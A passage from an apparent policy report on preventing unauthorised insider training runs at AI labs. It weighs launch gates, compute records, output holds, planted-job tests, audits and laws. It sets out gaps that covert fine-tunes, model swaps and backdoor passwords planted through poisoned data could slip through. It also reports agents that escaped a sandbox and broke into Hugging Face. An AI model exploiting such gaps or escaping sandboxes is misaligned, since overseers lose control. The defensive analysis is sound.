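The threat of punishment will not stop the insiders with the most to gain, so a developer needs controls that stop each kind of run before it does harm. The table below shows what a launch gate and compute accounting can prevent, separately and together. It assumes the gate refuses any job without a valid approval, the developer reconciles its records once a day, and a response can take up to 53 hours, the longest time in the earlier example.

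| Kind of run | Gate only | Accounting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert large run | Yes, if nobody can reach the chips without passing the gate | Usually, if reviewers work every day and the early checkpoints are of little use | Yes, if staff also follow up chip use that the log does not explain |
| Small covert fine-tune | Yes, if the gate checks which weights a job can reach. No, if it checks only size | No, if the insider can copy the model when the job ends | Yes, if the gate checks access to weights, or an output hold outlasts the review |
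| Tampered approved run | Only if reviewers read the code and data, and the gate blocks later changes | Only if the records include the code and data, and someone inspects them before deployment | On either of those conditions |
| Diverted allocation | Only if the approval limits which weights the project can read and save | Only if reviewers check what the chips did before anyone uses the model | Often, if both of those conditions hold |
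| Leader-approved run | Only if someone whom the leaders cannot dismiss can refuse it | Only if someone independent receives the records and can stop the run | Only if one of those people exists and acts in time |

Large covert runs are the easiest to prevent. Either refusing jobs at launch or checking compute records afterwards is usually enough, though checking records alone leaves the insider with checkpoints from up to two days of training.

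### The harder cases

A small covert fine-tune can get past both controls, because it falls below any practical size threshold and ends about two days before daily reconciliation leads to a response. To close this gap, the laboratory has to change one of the controls, either by making the gate check which weights a job can read and save or by adding an output hold.

Tampering inside an approved run escapes both controls unless the developer keeps the code and data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, describes three levels of protection:

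- Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits every trained model, and tracks all training data in a way that nobody can tamper with.
- Plan B leaves out the tracking of data.
- Plan C consists of the audits alone.

The author suspects that the leading companies are now at Plan C, and expects that even Plan B will not be enough in the end. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits the earlier evidence that audits miss narrow loyalties.

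At a Plan C company, according to Forethought's note, an insider would probably find it easier to fine-tune a separate copy and swap it for the model in use than to tamper with an approved run, since nobody would have audited the copy. The developer's records therefore have to cover deployment too. Before a model goes into service, software could compare a hash of its weights with the hash of the weights from the approved and audited run, and refuse to load the model if the hashes differ.

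The note also describes a password that switches off a model's guardrails. An insider could plant it by altering training data and use it months later, without another training run. A launch gate would have no job to refuse by then, and the compute records would show only ordinary use of an approved model. The remaining option is to inspect the training data before the run. Data generated midway through a run needs particular care, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model might design examples that look harmless. Forethought suggests using such data only if the company has tracked and checked where it came from.

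Neither control works against leaders who can grant approvals and edit logs. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. By August 2026 OpenAI considered the original framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

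OpenAI's newer guidelines, from September 2026, give more people the power to refuse. They concern frontier training runs, meaning those for its most capable models, that use reinforcement learning. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes a review by senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. If each had an independent 30% chance of refusing a harmful run, the chance of at least one refusal would be

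1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

But the guidelines also make a senior research leader responsible for the run, so one of the three reviewers may be its sponsor. With only two independent reviewers, the chance falls to 51%. Both may also owe their jobs to the chief executive, who could replace them.

The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the veto power. That would help against a leader's private run, but a single obstructive engineer could block honest work. Requiring two or three staff members to object together would reduce that risk.

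Records of a leader's run are useful only if they reach someone the leaders don't control. The scheduler could immediately copy each entry to storage that only an outside auditor or a board committee administers. The recipient also needs the power to act quickly, because leaders using the whole cluster could finish a large run within hours, long before a committee that meets monthly heard of it. The committee could authorize someone on call to freeze one job's output for a few days, until the committee meets. Leaders are more likely to accept this limited power than to let an outsider cancel their runs.

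### Whether to build the gate or the records first

When Google relied on monitoring alone, its staff fixed problems more than they prevented them, which favours refusing jobs at launch. The timing test also favours refusal for small fine-tunes.

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) put detection first. They ask developers to have robust tools for detecting AI agents that misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs, by the time agents do most of a developer's research and engineering. They mention rogue employees only briefly, but a tool that finds an agent's unauthorised run should also find an employee's, especially as an insider may use agents to do the work.

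The recommendation is the considered judgement of a two-day workshop of 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government, rather than a test result. The group also lists preventive limits on the compute available to experiments and a plan for cutting off an agent's access after suspicious activity. The proposal is therefore compatible with gates and leaves the developer to choose how much to block.

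The best argument for starting with records is that researchers can keep working at full speed while the developer learns what normal jobs look like. A developer that writes launch rules without this knowledge will refuse many honest jobs. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, but records can come into use sooner than a launch gate because schedulers already log most of what compute accounting needs.

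If AI agents do more of the research, the case for both controls gets stronger. Agents could submit far more jobs than people can review, which favours records. They also work fast enough to shorten the time between a job's start and its harmful use, which favours a gate. An automatic check burdens an agent little, since a wait of a few seconds does not break its concentration or frustrate it.

The developer should first build an identifier that links every job to an approval, because both controls need one. For jobs that can alter and save the best weights, it should enforce a gate as soon as it can, because late detection may be worthless. If 30 projects at the example laboratory use those weights and each needs a new approval every 30 days, approvers would decide only one request a day on average. For all other jobs, the developer can start with records and add refusals where it finds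 problems in them.

### Provisional starts

For the largest jobs, a person can decide while the job queues for chips, which costs almost nothing if the approver answers in time. The arrangement works less well when chips are free and the job could start immediately. A developer can then use a provisional start, in which the job begins without approval and stops automatically if approval does not arrive:

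1. The researcher submits the job, the scheduler starts it, and an approver gets a message with a deadline.
2. Software locks everything that the job writes, so that nobody can copy it or feed it to another job.
3. If the approver agrees before the deadline, the job continues and the lock becomes an ordinary output hold.
4. If the approver refuses or does not answer, the software saves a checkpoint, stops the job and frees its chips. A late approval lets the job resume from the checkpoint.

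The lock is essential because a 64-chip job with a four-hour deadline can use 256 accelerator-hours before it stops, more than five times what the covert fine-tune needs. Without the lock, an insider could also resubmit the job under a new name every four hours and continue from the last checkpoint. The lock makes every attempt start from the beginning, and the laboratory can limit each person to one provisional job at a time.

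Once software has locked the output, the length of the deadline affects mainly how much chip time a refused job wastes. Suppose 100 jobs a day start provisionally on 256 chips each, and approvers refuse two of them after four hours. The waste is

2 × 256 × 4 = 2,048 accelerator-hours

or less than 0.1% of the cluster's daily supply, compared with about 4% if the chips stood idle for all 100 jobs. The laboratory can therefore afford an overnight deadline of about 15 hours, so that jobs submitted in the evening do not stop at ten o'clock because the approver has gone home.

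In a related setting, OpenAI's guidelines already call for a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. In both designs, the job stops if nobody responds. This matters when the reviewer is busy or asleep, and it removes an insider's incentive to keep the reviewer from answering.

OpenAI's Control Room system shows that a company can stop jobs quickly across all its research machines. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job has an identifier, and that the software running a model asks Control Room for permission before producing an answer. After someone stops a job, its requests fail within 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay, which occurs because the software briefly stores permissions.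 If Control Room fails, all requests are blocked until it recovers. OpenAI had applied this rule to research on its most capable models and planned to extend it to other work within days.

Control Room acts when a model produces output, so it can halt reinforcement learning, which depends on that output. Supervised fine-tuning learns from fixed examples, so a supervised job might never trigger Control Room's check. Stopping an insider's supervised fine-tune would require a pause in the scheduler. Such a check would still be useful afterwards, because it could refuse to run any model that came from an unapproved job.

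### Output holds for small jobs

Few people will want to approve hundreds of small jobs a day, and most of those jobs finish before anyone could read the request. An output hold lets the jobs run without approval but delays the release of their results. The simplest hold has a fixed length. If it lasts 72 hours from the start of a job and the longest response takes 53, the laboratory has 19 hours to spare. If reviewers don't work weekends, the longest response takes 48 hours more, or 101 in total, and the hold ends 29 hours too soon. An insider who knows the reviewers' schedule will submit the job just before the weekend. Starting the hold when the job ends would add only six hours for a six-hour fine-tune.

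A 120-hour hold would cover an ordinary weekend but not a four-day holiday closure, when the longest response would take 149 hours. Releasing the weights only after reconciliation has cleared the job is better than a fixed timer, because a slow review then no longer helps the insider. It delays honest researchers instead, and they will complain until more reviewers are hired.

Releasing weights once a job clears is also faster for most people than the fixed 72-hour timer. With hourly logs and daily reconciliation, a job that matches its approval clears within 25 hours of starting. With hourly reconciliation, it clears in about two hours. Only the roughly 40 jobs a day without a valid approval have to wait for an inquiry. If a researcher cannot wait for the daily match, a reviewer can check that job at once. At 15 minutes each, 70 such requests a day would take 17.5 hours, the work of two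 or three people.

Researchers also need to use held weights inside the company. Someone might fine-tune a model, test it, and start the next fine-tune from the result, ten times in a row. If the weights from each six-hour step were held for a day before the next step could start, the sequence would take more than ten days instead of two and a half. The laboratory should let jobs in the same project read held weights, and put a hold on whatever those jobs write. This relies on the records of which job wrote each file. According to IT之家, OpenAI's guidelines similarly require that developers can easily identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models.

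An output hold cannot stop an insider from asking a model inside the cluster for advice on hacking or political strategy and taking away the answers, which are only text. Storing transcripts where the insider cannot delete them would help investigators, but the insider would still have the advice. The hold also releases a job's output as soon as reconciliation clears the job, so a diverted or tampered job with a valid approval passes unless someone reviews its code and data. That review is practical only for jobs on the best weights.

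The example laboratory could combine these designs as follows:

| Job | Before it starts | While it runs | Before anyone copies or deploys its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 chips or more | A person approves the run while the job queues | Software compares every restart with the approval | Reviewers check the code, data and final weights |
| 33 to 255 chips | Provisional start if chips are free | Automatic pause without approval by the deadline | Output hold until reconciliation |
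| Up to 32 chips, able to save the best weights | Software checks for a person's approval of the project | Software stops the job at its limits | Output hold until a reviewer has sampled the data |
| Other jobs up to 32 chips | Software checks for any valid approval | Software stops the job at its limits | Output hold until reconciliation |
| Evaluations | Software checks for any valid approval | Telemetry classifier looks for training | Only scores and transcripts leave the job |

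The rule on the best weights should apply to jobs of every size. The chip numbers come from the published traces and are reasonable starting points, but a laboratory with a different mix of jobs should adjust them.

### Testing with planted jobs

The developer can test the controls by having a few trusted people submit unapproved jobs without telling the reviewers. Each planted job should resemble one of the five kinds of run. To imitate a covert fine-tune, a tester could train a copy of the best weights on harmless data and try to move the result to a machine outside the project. To imitate a tampered run, the tester could slip marked examples into an approved dataset and see whether anyone finds them before training begins. Testing a leader-approved run is more delicate, but with the board's agreement, an executive could order a run for an odd purpose, and the board would see whether any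 approver refused.

The number of tests determines how much the results prove. If reviewers catch all n planted jobs, and each had the same chance p of escaping, the laboratory can be 95% confident that p is below the value for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With ten planted jobs, p could still be as high as 26%. With 59, p is below about 5%. The laboratory needs a separate count for each kind of run, since catching 59 large jobs doesn't show that it would catch small ones. Fifty-nine planted fine-tunes of 48 accelerator-hours each would use 2,832 accelerator-hours, about 0.1% of one day's supply, so the test would mainly take up reviewers' time. At five a month, the laboratory would finish in a year.

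Reviewers who pass these tests could still miss a real insider. The testers may lack the insider's skill, and they can try only the methods they think of. The test team should therefore include engineers who administer the cluster and know its gaps, and it should change its methods after each round.

Testing also creates a loophole, because an insider caught by reviewers could claim to be running a test. Before each test, the testers should file a sealed description with an outside auditor. The response team should lock a suspicious job's files before asking the auditor whether it was a test. Two people should have to agree on each planted job, since a tester who can run unapproved jobs alone has the power that the controls exist to limit.

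Another method is to replay a past incident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI fed the recorded activity to its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (a restricted environment for running software) and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but an unfamiliar case would be a harder test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it improved the system.

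A live incident in September provides a better test. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both incidents involved AI agents whose actions and reasoning the monitors could read. An employee can plan a covert run without leaving a transcript for monitors to read, so a developer should not assume it would detect one as quickly.

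### What to measure

For every planted or real case, the laboratory should measure the time from the start of the job until a person knows it is unapproved, and the time from the start until someone has locked every output file. It should report the longest times as well as the average. Suppose the team locks the files of nine planted jobs after 40 hours each, and those of a tenth, which began on a Friday evening, after 120 hours. The average is 48 hours, which is within a 72-hour hold, but the hold would have ended before the team locked the tenth job's files. If reviewers never find a job, its time is unlimited, and the laboratory has to report it separately rather than leave it out.

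The laboratory should track the share of emergency overrides reviewed by someone outside the team that used them. If engineers used the override 40 times last month and 34 of those uses were reviewed, the rate is 85%, and an insider's override had roughly a one-in-seven chance of going unreviewed. The laboratory should aim for 100%, which is realistic only if overrides are rare. It could also plant an override with a false justification to test whether reviewers check the reason or just mark the case as read.

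The share of chip time without a matching approval shows whether the records are complete. In the earlier invented example of a day's reconciliation, it was about 1.1%. The covert large run uses 1%, so the laboratory could not rule out such a run until it had explained most of the unmatched time. The percentage is almost useless for detecting small fine-tunes, so the laboratory should count unmatched jobs instead.

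People can improve these figures without improving the controls. A manager can eliminate unmatched chip time by issuing approvals after the jobs have run, or by granting approvals so broad that every job matches. The laboratory should therefore report late approvals separately and compare each project's limit with its actual use. It should also record how long researchers waited and how many refused jobs later proved legitimate.

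### What an outside auditor should ask to see

An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show will learn little about a leader's private run. OpenAI's guidelines state that auditors should have enough access to check whether a safety argument is valid, according to 卜. For compute controls, an auditor should ask for at least the following:

- Readings from the chips and an electricity meter for days that the auditor picks, to compare with the scheduler's log.
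- A list of everyone who can grant approvals, change limits, use the override or edit logs, with a record of every change to that list.
- The ten largest runs of the past quarter, with the approval for each, its date, and the code and data that the job actually read.
- All runs that an executive requested or approved personally, whatever their size.
- The results of every planted job, including the failures.
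- A random sample of closed inquiries, with the evidence that reviewers used to check each explanation.
- Every case in which someone released held weights early.

The auditor should then trace a few jobs in both directions, because examining only the list of approvals will not reveal unrecorded work or a substituted model. The auditor can expose unrecorded work by picking chips that were busy at a random moment and looking for the job and its approval. Working back from a deployed model to the run that produced it can expose a substituted model.

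Documents will not reveal everything, so the auditor should also speak privately to the engineers who run the cluster. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could interview or survey technical staff to track risks inside companies, and auditors could do the same. An engineer may know that a director's project received 5,000 chips without explanation, even if the allocation looks unremarkable in the records. The auditor needs to report directly to the board's independent members, and the executives under review should not be able to end the auditor's contract alone.

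### What laws, accords and companies require now

Most current commitments cover how models behave, and only a few provisions cover the people who train them. The most prominent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the accord as voluntary, with four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

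*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's commitment to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models" during training and deployment, and to prevent them from hacking. The four commitments include nothing about who may start a training run or what staff may use chips for, so a company could fulfil all of them while its engineers fine-tuned models without approval. Monitoring might catch a model with a secret loyalty, but the earlier audit results suggest that it could easily miss one.

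The accord's structure could still be useful, because a company that already has an outside auditor and an independent board committee could send its compute records to both and give the committee power to freeze a run. The accord doesn't require this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so one company's auditor may examine job approvals while another's looks only at model tests.

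California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to covering an employee's run. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. A covert fine-tune is one such modification. The law counts compute from both the original training and later fine-tuning, so a model altered in 48 accelerator-hours can still fall within its scope. A model that an insider covertly trained from scratch with 10²⁴ FLOP would fall outside it.

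SB 53 does not say how a developer must prevent unauthorised modification, so a company could satisfy the requirement with passwords and access lists, without a launch gate or compute accounting. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who schedules jobs and notices a leader's strange run may not be protected.

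According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois is the state that requires outside safety audits, in addition to the transparency plans and incident reports that states have begun to demand. The effect of the Illinois law, SB 315, on insider runs will depend on whether auditors examine how the company approves and records training jobs or only how it tests its models. In October 2026, California signed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation, but Crowell & Moring's summary of the bill does not mention controls on employees' use of compute.

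The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter names insiders among the threats that developers of the most capable models should protect against. The measures focus on access to unreleased weights and include background checks on people who can get that access. They would make it harder to steal a model or fine-tune it without permission. They would do less to stop an engineer with legitimate access from diverting an approved compute allocation, and they do not require approval for every training job.

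Companies' own frameworks have similar limits. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the California and EU requirements, covers models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when someone or something circumvents oversight. A privately trained model that never left the company might therefore fall outside the main process.

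OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it cannot yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. Someone from another team writes a dissent looking for flaws, the training team answers it, and senior leaders then decide.

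This works like a launch gate for large runs, but with a written argument in place of a simple approval. It covers whether the model might misbehave, not whether the person ordering the run has an honest purpose. The dissent could also cover that person's purpose if OpenAI asked its writer to consider who would benefit from the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to pretraining or to a covert fine-tune on example answers.

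Some of the safeguards would help against insiders anyway. The guidelines recommend that both people and AI agents review training datasets, which could expose poisoned data. They also recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, so nobody can alter them later. A developer could store job records and training data the same way. OpenAI reported that it was putting the recommendations into practice, but the public can't independently check its progress.

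OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company's safety advisory group may examine the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The reviews would give colleagues another chance to find a secret loyalty before an altered model came into wide use, but a model that an insider kept private would never reach them.

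The newest proposals would limit the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has suggested shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set threshold. It left open who would enforce the limits. One proposed measure of capability is how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published values come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Under such limits, leaders who wanted to exceed them would have a reason to hide a training run from their own staff as well as from regulators. Inspectors would then need the same independent compute records that a board needs to check its chief executive.
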